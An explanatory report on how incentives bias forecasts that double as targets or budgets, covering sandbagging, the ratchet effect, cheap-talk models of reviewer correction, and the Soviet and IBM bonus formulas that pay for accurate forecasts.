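# Forecasts used as targets: how incentives bias them and whether reviewers can correct them

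## When a forecast becomes a target

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen. A target is a number that an organisation uses to judge, pay or fund people, and a budget is the money it sets aside to carry out a plan. Textbooks separate forecasts from goals and plans. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals* defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as the available information allows, goals as what one would like to happen, and planning as working out which actions would bring the two into line. In practice, organisations often use a single number as forecast, target and budget. The forecaster then stands to gain or lose by the number they report, and so has a reason to report something other than what they expect.

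The problem occurs in sales offices, railway projects and finance ministries, and now in AI companies that predict when their own models will become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Organisations usually respond by having someone senior or independent check and adjust the forecast. It is much less clear whether this works, particularly when the checker belongs to the same organisation and shares its stake in the forecast.

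### The direction of the bias depends on the use

Suppose a sales manager expects to sell 100 units next quarter, and demand follows a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, so that sales land between 80 and 120 in about two quarters out of three. The manager sends one number to head office. Head office will make it the manager's quota and pay a £10,000 bonus for reaching it, and the warehouse will order stock to match.

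If the quota were all that mattered, the manager would do best to report a low forecast. A quota of 100 gives a 50% chance of the bonus, worth £5,000 on average. A quota of 80 gives an 84% chance, worth £8,400. Forecasting less than one expects to achieve, so that the target is easy to beat, is usually called sandbagging.

Now suppose that only the stock mattered, and that the manager earned a commission on every unit sold. A stock of 100 units runs short half the time, and a stock of 130 only about 7% of the time. The company pays for whatever is left over, so the manager would do best to report a high forecast. The textbook chapter *Sales and operations planning* describes both habits, and the University of Cologne also says that sales staff inflate demand forecasts because they fear running out of stock. Operations managers, whose pay often depends on costs, gain from a low forecast because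 it keeps production and inventory down.

When the same number serves as both forecast and target, the terms of the manager's pay determine which motive prevails. In *Paying People to Lie*, the economist Michael Jensen (2003) describes a sales vice-president at a large beverage company who forecast far too little demand for a holiday quarter so that he could easily beat the number. He insisted that the estimate was accurate, operations believed him, and the whole region ran out of the company's core product for the season.

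A manager's motive can also reverse within a year. *How algorithms and human conversations can remove forecasts' bias perception* (Lukas Löhlein and two colleagues, FM magazine, 2021) describes managers who hide a likely surplus in the early months to keep a buffer and hold on to their resources. If the target later looks doubtful but still within reach, the same managers may inflate the forecast to keep headquarters from intervening.

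The pattern is different again when a project promoter needs approval. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes forecasters who deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win funding over competing projects. A reviewer who knows only that a forecaster has a stake therefore can't tell which way to correct the forecast. The reviewer also has to know what it will be used for.

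### Telling incentive bias from other errors

Forecasts go wrong for several reasons, only some of which involve the forecaster's stake. Honest error comes from poor data, poor models or bad luck, and it should fall on both sides of the truth and roughly average out. Optimism bias is a consistent error towards good outcomes, made by a forecaster who sincerely believes the forecast. Incentive bias is a consistent error caused by the forecaster's stake.

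That last definition deliberately leaves out intent. Mello (2009), in *The Impact of Sales Forecast Game Playing on Supply Chains*, uses a narrower term, "game playing", for intentional manipulation of the forecasting process for advantage. But intent is much harder to observe than stakes, and Jensen himself thinks that almost nobody in a budget negotiation consciously believes they are lying.

Deliberate caution can be mistaken for bias. Suppose a lost sale costs the company three times as much as an unsold unit. The company then minimises its expected loss by stocking enough to meet demand three times in four, which in the example is about 113 units. Ordering 113 is sensible, although the manager still expects to sell 100. But if someone records 113 as the forecast, the next reader cannot tell caution from exaggeration. Sponsors of public works face the same choice when they set a budget.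 On the figures Flyvbjerg gives for British road schemes, a sponsor who accepts an even chance of overrunning should add 15% to a £100 million estimate, and one who accepts only a one-in-five chance should add 32%. Both budgets are based on the same record of past projects and differ only in how much risk the sponsor will bear.

To separate these errors, Flyvbjerg starts with the pattern of mistakes. If bad data and models were to blame, errors in project forecasts should average near zero and shrink as methods improve, and he finds that they do neither. This is decent evidence against honest error, but if governments tend to approve whichever projects look cheapest, the approved ones will overrun on average even when every forecaster was honest. The pattern also can't separate optimism from misrepresentation, since both make projects look better than they are. To tell those two apart, researchers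 need to compare forecasts made under different stakes.

A forecaster's average error can be written as $o + bs$, where $o$ is the error they would make with nothing at stake, $s$ is the size of the stake and $b$ is how strongly they respond to it. Data on one group are enough to estimate only the sum. If two groups have the same information and the same $o$ but different stakes, their average errors differ by $b(s_1 - s_2)$, which isolates the effect of the stakes. Outside a laboratory, it is often doubtful that $o$ is the same, because sales departments may attract optimists. Pennings, van Dalen and Rook (2019), in *Coordinating judgmental forecasting*, dealt with this problem by running a laboratory experiment that simulated planning between departments. Departmental roles without pay attached produced intentional biases of 8% of the forecast, and tying pay to the role raised this to 14%.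 More than half of the bias therefore appeared without pay, which suggests that an organisation can remove the bonus and still receive biased forecasts.

The other approach follows the same forecasters before and after a rule changes. Their temperament stays the same while their incentives change. The economy may change too, so a good study also tracks forecasters to whom the new rule did not apply.

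Researchers can also vary the reward for accuracy. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, collected sales forecasts from 6,594 American firms and checked them against a payment company's transaction records. They paid a flat fee for taking part and a bonus for accuracy, so neither payment gave respondents a reason to report high or low. The forecasts were still 16% too optimistic on average, which looks like fairly pure optimism bias. Yet among firms randomly assigned the highest reward, $400 for coming within 10% of actual revenue, average optimism fell by about three quarters. Bloom and colleagues conclude that owners are partly aware of their optimism, and suggest that they may keep it up to motivate themselves, their staff or their investors. The $400 may instead have simply made people think harder. Under either explanation, what a forecaster sincerely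 believes is harder to separate from what suits them than the definitions imply.

### Targets that change the outcome

All of these methods compare forecasts with what happened later. A target can change what happens later, and then the comparison misleads.

The sales manager in the earlier example expects to sell 100 but reports 80. Customers want 100, but the warehouse stocks only 80, so the region sells 80 and the forecast looks perfect. Nobody records the 20 customers who leave with nothing, so an analyst who scored forecasts against sales would rank this manager among the best in the company.

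People also adjust results to match the forecast. Jensen reports a five-year comparison of planned and actual results at one company that tied bonuses to net income. Net income was the only planned figure the company ever met. Revenues and expenses were each at least 10% off. Revenues usually fell short, and managers cut spending, mostly on research and investment, until net income met the plan. The match between planned and actual net income was therefore not evidence that the company forecast well.

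Steering results toward a target can be expensive. To book a sale in the right quarter, managers at a heavy equipment maker in England shipped unfinished machines to the Netherlands and completed them in a warehouse near the customer, at extra cost. When a bonus has a maximum, people stop once they have earned it. Jensen cites the sociologist Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded how he and the other lathe operators held back output under a piece-rate scheme. Roy estimated that ending the practice would raise productivity by between 33% and 150%. His estimate comes from one shop around the middle of the last century, so the size of the figure should not carry much weight.

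A target may worsen results once people see that they will miss it. In January 2001 Chrysler began paying its dealers according to how much of a monthly sales target they met. It paid nothing below about 75% of the target and $500 a vehicle above 110%. In April, dealers saw early in the month that they would miss the target and cut their orders. Chrysler's sales fell 18% that month, while the industry's fell about 10%.

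Costs tend to drift up to the budget. Flyvbjerg quotes a saying from the construction business, "Reserves will be spent simply because they are there". This can make a reviewer's estimate look more accurate than it was. Suppose a road would cost £110 million under tight control, and a reviewer raises the estimate from £100 million to £132 million. If the contractors then spend £132 million, the reviewer's figure looks exactly right, and the extra £22 million looks like proof that the original estimate was too low.

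Reviewers can partly remedy this by examining quantities that nobody's pay depended on, such as the revenues and expenses behind that suspiciously accurate net income, or by looking for results that bunch just above a threshold. Outcomes that the forecaster has little power to change are better still, but they are scarce inside companies, which give managers targets precisely because managers can influence the result.

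### Four kinds of review

In the rest of this report, a reviewer is anyone who examines a forecast and may change, reject or replace it before others use it. Reviewers work in four main ways.

- A superior adjusts the number. In the monthly planning cycle that *Sales and operations planning* sets out, the departments agree on a forecast, senior managers can then alter the resulting plans, and the finance department sometimes has a veto.
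- A rule adds a fixed percentage. The additions to road budgets above are of this kind, and in transport planning their name is uplifts. A statistical version fits a line through past forecasts and outcomes and passes each new forecast through it. If a region has always sold 1.25 times its forecast, a report of 80 becomes 100. The textbook chapter *Human judgment* carries a warning that forecasters who know about such a correction may try to outsmart it. Here the manager need only report 64.
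- Someone outside the team makes a second estimate. In the two multinationals that Löhlein and his colleagues studied for FM magazine, headquarters ran its own algorithmic forecast beside those of the business units. At one of them, a chemical company, units then had to justify any departure from the central figure.
- The organisation takes the forecast away from the interested party and gives it to another body. Some governments do this with budget forecasts. Among companies, *Sales and operations planning* cites a 2006 survey in which 38% of responding organisations had a separate forecasting group, although only 62% of those groups owned the forecasting process.

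These differ in how much the reviewer needs to know. A fixed percentage requires a record of comparable past cases but no knowledge of the current one, whereas a second estimate requires nearly as much knowledge as the first. They also differ in whose interests affect the number, since a superior usually has a target too. At the company whose net income was always on plan, the chief financial officer and the chief strategy officer began each year with Wall Street analysts' expectations and worked backwards to a profit target. The divisions' forecasts never added up to it, so the chief executive bargained with the division heads over who would absorb the gap, and the better negotiators absorbed less. Review changed the forecasts, but the size of the change depended on what headquarters had to deliver and on who argued well, neither of which shows how far a given division had sandbagged.

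### Jensen's argument

Jensen makes the strongest general case that this kind of correction fails. Managers know things about their markets that their superiors need for planning. Once pay depends on the gap between result and budget, a manager who shares that knowledge gets a harder target, so managers understate what is possible. Superiors expect this and overstate what is possible to offset it. Neither side then has a reason to give an accurate figure, and the company plans production, hiring and inventory on numbers that both have distorted. Jensen adds that the habit spreads from budgets to dealings with the board and the stock market.

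He blames the shape of the pay scheme and would keep budgets for planning. A typical executive bonus starts at about 80% of target and stops growing at about 120%, so near either point a small shift in results, or in the target, can change the bonus a lot or not at all. His remedy is to make pay rise in a straight line with results, whatever the target. If the sales manager earns £100 for each unit sold, then selling 100 units pays £10,000 whether the forecast was 80 or 100, and sandbagging gains nothing. The formula must also stay fixed from year to year. If the company resets it each year from last year's results, the problem returns, because a good year makes the next year's bonus harder to earn (the ratchet effect).

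The remedy does not remove every incentive to bias a forecast. A manager on a straight commission still wants plenty of stock, and so has reason to exaggerate demand. Jensen's preferred measure, profit after a charge for the capital used, would help because unsold stock would count against the manager. It would not help with a project promoter, whose reward is the approval itself. Money may also not be the only motive. Jensen cites a laboratory study by Schweitzer and colleagues in which 48% of people who had just missed a goal lied about their performance when reaching the goal paid, and 35% lied when it paid nothing. Among people in a similar position who were told only to do their best, 15% lied.

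Jensen's evidence is mostly cases, many of them from press reports and lawsuits, and he concedes that there are no good estimates of the total cost of gaming. But he also quotes a review by Edwin Locke of more than 500 studies of goal-setting, about 90% of which had positive results, and one survey of real organisations put the average gain in performance at 16%. Jensen replies that such studies seldom measure the cost of gaming. That is a fair objection, but it is still unknown whether the gains exceed that cost.

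Jensen's remark about monitoring is the part of the argument that matters most for reviewers. Jensen writes that as long as pay has kinks in it, direct monitoring is the only way around the incentives, and that monitoring is difficult because it requires specific knowledge that managers have and the people watching them lack.

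## What a reviewer can correct in theory

Economists have modeled how much of a better-informed forecaster's information a reviewer can recover when each anticipates the other's behavior. In these models, the reviewer can correct the forecast perfectly, partly or not at all, depending on what the reviewer knows and how much the forecaster loses by reporting falsely.

In the easiest case, the sales manager from the earlier example, who earns a commission and wants plenty of stock, always adds exactly 20 units to the forecast. A reviewer who knows this can subtract 20 from a forecast of 120 to get the 100 units the manager honestly expects to sell. Actual sales will still vary around that number.

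Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides, explains why a manager keeps exaggerating even after the reviewer sees through it. Let $b$ be the amount the manager adds. The manager gains one unit for every unit by which the reviewer's estimate rises, and incurs a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}cb^2$ for misreporting, where $c$ sets how steeply the penalty climbs. The penalty rises at a rate of $cb$ per unit of exaggeration, so the manager stops when $cb = 1$, or $b = 1/c$. If $c$ is 0.05, that is 20 units. The reviewer can do the same calculation and subtract 20, but the manager still can't gain by turning honest, because the reviewer would take an honest 100 for an inflated 80. The reviewer loses no information, and the manager incurs a penalty of $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.05 \times 20^2 = 10$ without misleading the reviewer.

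Jiang says that this result does not seem to fit the empirical findings. One reason may be that readers seldom know the manager's motive so exactly.

### When the reviewer does not know the size of the bias

Suppose that the truth varies from quarter to quarter around 100, and the bias around 20. Both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 15, and neither depends on the other. The manager reports 140, which is 20 more than the average report of 120. Demand may be strong, or the manager may be exaggerating more than usual. Since truth and bias vary equally, the reviewer's best guess is that each accounts for half of the extra 20, which puts the truth at 110. In general,

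$$\text{estimate} = 100 + w(\text{report} - 120), \qquad w = \frac{15^2}{15^2 + 15^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

This correction removes the average bias and gives the report half weight, which leaves an error with a standard deviation of $15\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 10.6. The standard deviation would be 15 if the reviewer ignored the report and guessed 100 every quarter. It would also be 15 if the reviewer only subtracted 20 from the report, because the estimate would still include all the quarter-to-quarter variation in the bias.

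The example simplifies a model that the accounting researchers Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia published in *Reporting Bias* (2000). In their version the manager chooses the bias after considering how the reader will react. Nguyen (2015), in slides also called *Reporting Bias*, works through the algebra. Let $x$ be the number of units the manager would add if the reviewer believed every word. A reviewer who gives the report weight $w$ makes exaggeration worth only $w$ times as much, so the manager adds $wx$. The reviewer knows roughly how large $x$ tends to be but not its value this quarter. Leaving out the manager's own uncertainty about demand, the weight has to satisfy

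$$w = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + w^2\sigma_x^2}$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the truth and $\sigma_x$ that of the motive. The example above is the case in which $x$ averages 40 with a standard deviation of 30. The formula also gives the result when the reviewer learns more.

| What the reviewer knows | Weight on the report | Average exaggeration | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
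| Starting case | 0.50 | 20 | 10.6 |
| Uncertainty about the motive halved | 0.68 | 27 | 8.5 |
| Motive known exactly | 1.00 | 40 | 0 |
| Uncertainty about demand halved | 0.34 | 14 | 6.1 |

Learning about the manager's motive, such as how the manager is paid, improves the reviewer's estimate but increases exaggeration, because the reviewer trusts the report more and exaggerating becomes more worthwhile. Learning about demand from another source also improves the estimate, but it reduces exaggeration because the reviewer relies less on the report. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019), a study of company accounts, draws the same distinction and calls it crucial. The amount of exaggeration is therefore a poor measure of how well a review works. In the table, the largest exaggeration occurs with the only perfect estimate.

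There is some evidence that readers behave this way. Ferri and colleagues (2018), cited by Jiang, studied the more detailed disclosures of executive pay that American companies made from 2006. They found, as predicted, that investors put more weight on reported earnings when less uncertain about managers' motives.

### Why a fixed cut invites a response

A reviewer could skip the statistics and cut every forecast by 20%. A manager who wants stock for 100 then reports 125, which the cut brings back to 100. An honest colleague who reports 100 gets stock for only 80, and so has a reason to report 125 next quarter.

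The manager may also want more stock than an honest forecast would justify. If the reviewer cuts forecasts by 20%, a manager who expects to sell 100 units reports 150 to get 120. The reviewer later notices that reports run 50% above sales and cuts them by a third instead, so the manager reports 180 and gets 120 again. The manager eventually stops raising the forecast when misreporting causes too much trouble, for instance having to defend a forecast of 180 with an order book that supports 100.

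### When a false report costs nothing

Some forecasters face almost no penalty for biasing their forecasts. Jiang gives the example of company managers' earnings forecasts, for which American law provides a "safe harbor" that limits liability if the forecast proves wrong. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models the extreme case, in which the forecaster can send any message without penalty.

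In the standard example, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The reviewer wants the final number to equal the true value, while the forecaster wants it to be 0.05 higher. On a scale from 0 to 200 units of stock, that gap would be 10 units. Both sides know the gap, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the final number and the one it wants.

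The reviewer can't correct the report by subtracting 0.05, as in the easy case, because the forecaster would raise the report in response. Suppose the truth is 0.30 and the forecaster wants 0.35. If the reviewer takes reports at face value, the forecaster reports 0.35. If the reviewer starts to subtract 0.05, the forecaster reports 0.40, and so on. Exact reports are never credible, because the forecaster can always get a better result by reporting a slightly higher number, without penalty.

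Vague reports can be credible. With a gap of 0.05, at most three distinct messages survive:

- "Low" means that the truth is below 0.133, and the reviewer chooses the midpoint, 0.067.
- "Middle" means that it lies between 0.133 and 0.467, and the reviewer chooses 0.30.
- "High" means that it is above 0.467, and the reviewer chooses 0.733.

A forecaster who knows the true value is 0.40 wants the reviewer to choose 0.45. If the forecaster answers "middle", the reviewer chooses 0.30, which is 0.15 too low. If the forecaster answers "high", the reviewer chooses 0.733, which is 0.28 too high. No answer leads to a choice between these two, so the forecaster does best to answer honestly with "middle". The boundary between two answers is the true value at which the forecaster is indifferent between them. At a true value of 0.133, for example, the forecaster wants 0.183, which is halfway between the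 reviewer's choices for "low" (0.067) and "middle" (0.30).

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides, derives the general rule. If $a_i$ are the boundaries and $b$ is the gap in interests, then

$$a_{i+1} = 2a_i - a_{i-1} + 4b$$

so each range is wider than the one below it by $4b$, here 0.2. If the first range has width $a_1$, three ranges take up $3a_1 + 0.6$, and setting that equal to 1 gives 0.133. Four ranges would need at least 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which does not fit. Once the gap reaches 0.25 even two ranges don't fit, and the forecaster's messages carry no information. The general theorem still stands, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, had to repair its proof.

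The loss of precision is large compared with the disagreement that causes it. The reviewer's error has a standard deviation of about 0.126 when all three messages are in use, and 0.289 with no report at all. If the reviewer let the forecaster choose the number, the error would be 0.05 every time. In this example, the reviewer therefore does better to hand over the decision than to review it, provided the reviewer can promise not to step in afterwards. Handing over the decision compares much less favourably when the disagreement is 0.25 or more, and above 0.289 the reviewer does better to ignore the forecaster and choose 0.5.

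The ranges widen in the direction of the bias, so "high" is the vaguest message of the three. The reviewer learns more from a forecast that goes against the forecaster's interest. Jiang describes a related model of stock analysts by Morgan and Stocken (2003), in which investors cannot tell which analysts share their interests. In that model, analysts can credibly convey bad news but not good news.

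A second forecaster can help. Wolitzky shows that if two forecasters both know the truth, and the reviewer can respond to any disagreement with a decision they both dislike, honest reporting by both can be an equilibrium, though he notes that such a decision may not be realistic. There is also always an equilibrium in which the forecaster talks at random and the reviewer ignores what is said, so the most informative outcome is not guaranteed.

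Most real forecasts fall somewhere between easy and hard to misreport. A division head can easily say "a strong year", but forging the customer orders behind the claim is much harder. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, models a sender who has both kinds of message, and finds that as misreporting gets easier, the result approaches that of Crawford and Sobel's model. A reviewer who asks for evidence that is hard to fake pushes in the opposite direction.

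### When good results raise the next target

So far the forecaster has made one report, but in an organisation the reviewer will see the result and use it to set the next target. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this practice almost universal in economic planning and modelled the ratchet effect it creates.

Suppose head office pays £100 for every unit sold above target, and each year moves the target halfway towards the latest result. A manager who sells one extra unit this year earns an extra £100. Next year's target is then half a unit higher, which costs the manager £50. The following year's is a quarter of a unit higher, which costs £25, and the loss keeps halving each year after that. If later sales stay the same, a manager who stays long enough loses almost the whole £100, while one who retires at the end of this year keeps it all. Managers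 who expect to stay longest therefore have the most reason to hold back sales.

*The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* traces the problem from Soviet factory targets to capitalist firms. When a firm installs new machinery, neither the firm nor its workers know at first what a reasonable rate of work is. Adjusting the standard as results come in makes sense, but workers who know this will happen have a reason to work slowly while the firm is watching. Van der Stede (2015), in *Target ratcheting*, describes targets that rise after a good year but do not fall after a bad one. He adds that budget holders who expect to lose whatever they leave unspent will spend more than they need.

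The ratchet also hides the bias from the reviewer. A manager who fears the ratchet holds sales down to match a low forecast. As with the understocked warehouse, the record then shows no forecast error, and any adjustment based on that record will be too small.

### Inflation that deceives nobody

Jeremy Stein applied similar reasoning to the stock market, partly in response to Jensen. Jensen had argued in 1986 that managers who care about their share price have no reason to sacrifice the future for current earnings, because an efficient market would not be fooled. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) accepts that the market is not fooled and shows that managers still sacrifice the future for current earnings.

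In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for example by cutting customer service that would have built loyalty. Investors cannot see the cut, but they know that managers are tempted, so they subtract from reported earnings the amount they expect managers to have added. Each manager takes that subtraction as given. If investors are going to subtract £5 million, the company of a manager who adds nothing appears to have earned £5 million less than it did. Stein compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if managers didn't inflate earnings and investors believed the reported figures, but each manager would then gain by inflating them.

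The model also shows what drives the waste. Let $r$ be the discount rate, $\pi$ the share of their stock that managers sell at today's price, and $\alpha_0$ the weight that investors give to current earnings when they predict future ones. Managers go on borrowing from next year until the last pound costs

$$\frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1 + \frac{\pi\alpha_0}{r}\right)$$

If the discount rate is 10%, managers sell a tenth of their shares, and investors give current earnings half weight, managers will give up to about £1.83 of the company's money next year for an extra £1 this year. That extra £1 is worth at most £1.10 next year to the company. The investors' estimate of the company is right throughout.

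The managers Stein describes change what the company does, whereas a forecaster may only change a number. But the manufacturer Jensen describes did the same as Stein's managers when it shipped unfinished machines to the Netherlands, and a reviewer who had subtracted those sales perfectly would not have saved it the shipping costs. Correcting a number doesn't remove the reason for inflating it. To remove that, the organisation has to change what it rewards, for example with a bonus formula that pays for accuracy.

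### Assumptions that decide the matter

Each model gives the reviewer some advantage that real reviewers may lack. The most important is knowing the manager's stake, including its direction. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, the stake $x$ can be negative, as it would be for a sales manager who cares more about an easy quota than about stock. A reviewer who thinks high and low bias are equally likely has no average bias to subtract and can only give the report less weight. Nguyen points out that the manager gains from this uncertainty. When $\sigma_x$ is larger than the average of $x$, managers are on the whole better off being able to bias their reports, but when the direction is fairly clear, as in the worked example, they would be better off if they couldn't.

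Reviewers also need to see outcomes soon and often enough to learn the bias. Suppose sales vary around the manager's honest expectation with a standard deviation of 20, and the bias varies with a standard deviation of 15, as before. The gap between report and sales then has a standard deviation of 25. To estimate the average bias with a standard error of 5 units, the reviewer needs 25 quarters of results, a little over six years, during which the manager's pay and habits must not change. Someone who reviews railway forecasts may see only a few comparable outcomes in a career. Slow outcomes also make misreporting less risky, since the forecaster may have moved on before anyone can check.

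Repeated dealings help the reviewer learn and give the forecaster a reputation to protect, but they also create the ratchet effect. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the forecaster trusts the reviewer not to exploit good news. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* reports research by Jasmijn Bol and Jeremy Lill, who found that where trust existed, managers did not raise targets unfairly and employees kept working after meeting their targets.

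These models also assume that the reviewer wants the right answer, which is the assumption most likely to fail when the review is done inside an organisation. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the difference between the two sides' interests prevents honest reporting. If the reviewer also wants a number 0.05 above the truth, the forecaster can report the truth exactly, and the reviewer will then knowingly approve a number that is 0.05 too high. An internal reviewer who shares the forecaster's stake may therefore be better informed than an outsider and still pass on a worse forecast. An outsider who relies on that forecast then faces a biased source, as the reviewer did in the original model.

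Models alone can't show how large these effects are in practice, because the effects depend on quantities such as $c$, the cost of misreporting, which Jiang notes theorists usually take as given. Even the ratchet may be weaker than the arithmetic suggests. *The Ratchet Effect*, a *Management Science* study, used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and found that targets rose after good results, but rejected the idea that this undermined managers' incentives.

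The theory can also underestimate how useful biased forecasts are. If a sales department always wants more stock, regardless of demand, and faces no penalty for what it forecasts, the standard model predicts that its forecasts will contain no information. Scheele (2017), in *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm*, compared 48 months of forecasts with actual demand for four products at a global pharmaceutical company. The forecasts were 16.2% too high on average, but they still rose and fell with demand. Scheele points to earlier experiments between firms, where researchers attributed such results to people's wish to trust and to be trustworthy. At the pharmaceutical company, this wish was enough to keep the forecasts useful but not to remove their bias.

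## Paying forecasters to be accurate

An organisation can try to make honesty the forecaster's best choice instead of correcting forecasts. Jensen's straight-line commission removes the reason to sandbag, but it does not reward an accurate forecast. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), Weitzman had already considered dropping targets in this way. He objected that planners need to know in advance roughly what each factory will make, because other factories depend on it. A shortage of an intermediate good can be disastrous, and an unexpected surplus is almost worthless. He therefore analysed a bonus formula that pays for both a high result and an accurate prediction of it.

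### The Soviet bonus formula

The Soviet government introduced the formula in 1971 and made it mandatory for every enterprise. Planners first propose a target $t$ and a bonus $B$ for meeting it. The enterprise then names its own figure $f$, and its planned bonus rises by a rate $b$ for every unit it adds, or falls by $b$ for every unit it takes away. Once the enterprise has produced its actual output $y$, each unit above $f$ earns a smaller rate $a$, and each unit of shortfall costs a larger rate $c$:

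$$\text{bonus} = B + b(f - t) + \begin{cases} a(y - f) & \text{if } y \ge f \\ -c(f - y) & \text{if } y < f \end{cases} \qquad 0 < a < b < c$$

Suppose head office proposes a target of 80 units and a bonus of £8,000 to the sales manager, with rates of £50, £100 and £150 per unit. If the manager forecasts 100 units and sells 120, the bonus is £8,000 plus 20 × £100 for the higher forecast plus 20 × £50 for the sales above that forecast, or £11,000.

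| Forecast | Bonus if sales are 80 | Bonus if sales are 100 | Bonus if sales are 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | £8,000 | £9,000 | £10,000 |
| 100 | £7,000 | £10,000 | £11,000 |
| 120 | £6,000 | £9,000 | £12,000 |

For any given level of sales, the manager earns most if the forecast was exactly right. The manager also earns more by selling more, whatever the forecast was, and so has no reason to stop on reaching it.

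The manager doesn't know sales in advance, so consider what happens on adding one unit to the forecast. If sales reach the new figure, that unit earns $b$ instead of $a$, a gain of $b - a$. If they don't, the manager collects $b$ for the promise and pays $c$ for the shortfall, a loss of $c - b$. Let $p$ be the probability that sales fall below the forecast. Adding units pays until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

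$$(1-p)(b-a) = p(c-b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{b-a}{c-a}$$

If the rates are in the ratio 1:2:3, $p$ is one half, so the manager does best to report the median, which is 100 in the running example.

The best report depends on the rates. If the shortfall rate is £250, $p$ drops to a quarter and the best report is about 87. Someone who doesn't know the rates will mistake that figure for sandbagging. Weitzman suggests setting $b$ to the value of a unit promised in advance, $a$ to the value of a unit that arrives unexpectedly, and $c$ to the cost of an unexpected shortfall of one unit. That cost would be high for raw materials, where a shortfall spreads through later stages of production. Soviet instructions specified only that $a$ should be at least 30% below $b$ and $c$ at least 30% above it, and Weitzman saw no sign that planners had seriously analysed the rates. He also shows that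 people who dislike risk will report less than the formula predicts. Head office can't work out how much less unless it knows how cautious they are.

Forecasters can often work harder to make a forecast come true, which turns the forecast into a promise. Suppose the manager can always find one more customer, at a cost in effort equivalent to £120. That is less than the £150 penalty, so the manager will make up any shortfall. In Weitzman's model, £120 then replaces £150 in the formula, $p$ becomes 5/7, and the best report rises to about 111. The warehouse can rely on this number because sales will never fall below it, although without the extra effort they would have done so five times in seven.

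### How the Soviet and IBM schemes fared

Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but withheld final judgement until there was evidence from practice. There were already reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding it, and that planners were unsure how strictly to apply the formula when circumstances changed.

Kushnirsky (1982), who had worked at a Soviet planning research institute, describes a forerunner of the formula. The economic reform of 1965 paid enterprises at a higher rate for planned output than for output above the plan, to encourage ambitious targets, but enterprises set even lower ones. They could make up for the reduced rate by exceeding the plan by more. A low target also made them less likely to miss the plan, and the authorities penalised enterprises and punished managers for missing it. For the same output, a higher target would still have earned a larger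 bonus, so fear of punishment was probably the stronger reason. In terms of the later formula, the true penalty for a shortfall was far above the official $c$. If each unit of shortfall costs the sales manager the equivalent of £1,000, the best report falls to about 68.

In the late 1960s Gosplan, the state planning committee, went back to reviewing targets and began to investigate for itself how demanding each enterprise's should be. It sent teams to inspect production capacity at representative enterprises, and it looked for a single index of how demanding a plan was. Kushnirsky thought the inspections were at least more successful than the index. In 1980, nine years after the new bonus formula was introduced, Gosplan was still issuing instructions for calculating the index, which it would hardly have needed if enterprises had been willingly reporting what they could produce.

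There is less direct evidence on the 1971 formula. Grigoriadis writes in university lecture slides that it did not work in practice because planners raised the next target, which is the ratchet effect again. A simple calculation makes this plausible. If head office raises next year's proposed target by half a unit for every unit in this year's forecast, and leaves the £8,000 unchanged, each unit added to the forecast costs the manager £50 next year. That is also the most an added unit can earn this year, so the manager never gains by forecasting more than the lowest plausible sales.

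Weitzman knew about this problem but left it out of his analysis. Planners were supposed to fix the numbers for five years at a time, and he expected the delay to make the ratchet much weaker. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, a comment on Weitzman's paper, Snowberger (1977) began to analyse the case in which planners adjust later targets to past performance. According to *Ratchet Effect*, an encyclopedia article, Soviet policymakers tried again in the 1980s to weaken the ratchet by lengthening the plan period to five years, but the problem remained because managers' bonuses still depended mainly on annual output targets.

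IBM in Brazil used a similar scheme, which its designer, Jacob Gonik, published in 1978. As Chen (2005) describes in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, each salesperson forecast sales in their own territory and was paid based on both the forecast and the result. The company wanted to reward effort, but sales alone are a poor measure of it because a hard-working salesperson in a bad market may sell little. A quota that reflected the territory's potential would have solved this, but only the salesperson knew that potential. Gonik reported that the scheme worked, but Chen gives no independent figures.

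Chen also asks whether Gonik's formula is the best of its type, using a model in which the salesperson knows whether the market is strong or weak and the company must decide production before it sees demand. He compares it with a menu of pay plans, each a fixed salary plus a commission on every unit sold. For example, the menu might offer £5,000 plus £40 a unit or £1,000 plus £80 a unit. A salesperson who expects to sell 80 units would choose the first (£8,200 against £7,400), and one who expects to sell 120 would choose the second (£10,600 against £9,800), so the company can infer from the choice which market to expect. In Chen's calculations the best menu gave the company a higher profit than the best version of Gonik's scheme, apparently because Gonik's could not induce different amounts of effort in strong and weak markets. Chen's result is theoretical, but researchers have since tested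 penalties for forecast error on people, in laboratories and in a pilot at a drug company.

### When the forecaster has another stake

The penalty for a slightly wrong forecast is small. With the original rates, and sales that vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, an honest forecast of 100 earns the manager about £9,200 on average. A forecast of 90 or 110 earns about £9,100. If the manager also wants stock, and values each extra unit in the forecast at £20, the manager's best forecast rises to about 110. If head office multiplied all three rates by ten, it would be about 101. The bias depends on how much the manager values a higher forecast relative to the reward for accuracy. At the original rates, a value of £50 a unit would be enough to make the manager exaggerate without limit.

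Project promoters usually have far more at stake than this. Weitzman proposed using the formula for government contracts, such as one to build a pilot nuclear reactor, so that the contractor would reveal its best estimate of the cost at the start. That could work once the contractor has the job. If the estimate also determines whether the reactor gets built, a contractor that expects £20 million in profit will give up £10 million in bonus to get a low estimate accepted.

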